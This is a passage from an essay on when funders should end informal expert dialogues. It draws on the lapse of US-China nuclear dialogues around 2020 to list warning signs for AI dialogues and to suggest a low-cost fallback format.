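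The Americans gave the Chinese until March 2020 to hold another overdue round in Beijing, but the Chinese did not hold it. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* reports that the Pentagon agency paying for the sessions then ended them. The Trump administration was also frustrated that China would not join arms control talks with the United States and Russia.

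The agency had good reasons to stop, but the timing was unlucky because Chinese officials came to fear an American attack later that year. Some of the contacts outlasted the funding. In September 2020, a dozen experts from the two countries held a two-day workshop to review years of nuclear dialogues.

Funders of AI dialogues could watch for similar signs:

- Contacts repeatedly fail to answer unannounced calls.
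- One side keeps sending more junior people, or keeps failing to host.
- Nobody in one of the delegations can reach a serving official any more.
- Another dialogue has nearly the same members and covers the same subjects.
- An official channel has begun to do the same job better.
- A government cites the dialogue as a reason to refuse official talks.

One bad sign should not be enough to close a dialogue. Restarting it later can be expensive, which is also why mine owners put up with losses for a while before closing a mine. The sign may also have a temporary cause, such as a visa problem or an illness that leaves a delegation junior for one year. If several bad signs last for two years, the funder should probably stop paying for full sessions.

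It could still keep a reduced version going, with an up-to-date contact list, a video call every few months and one part-time organiser. At $50,000 a year, this version would only need to add a twentieth of a point of usability to cover its cost.
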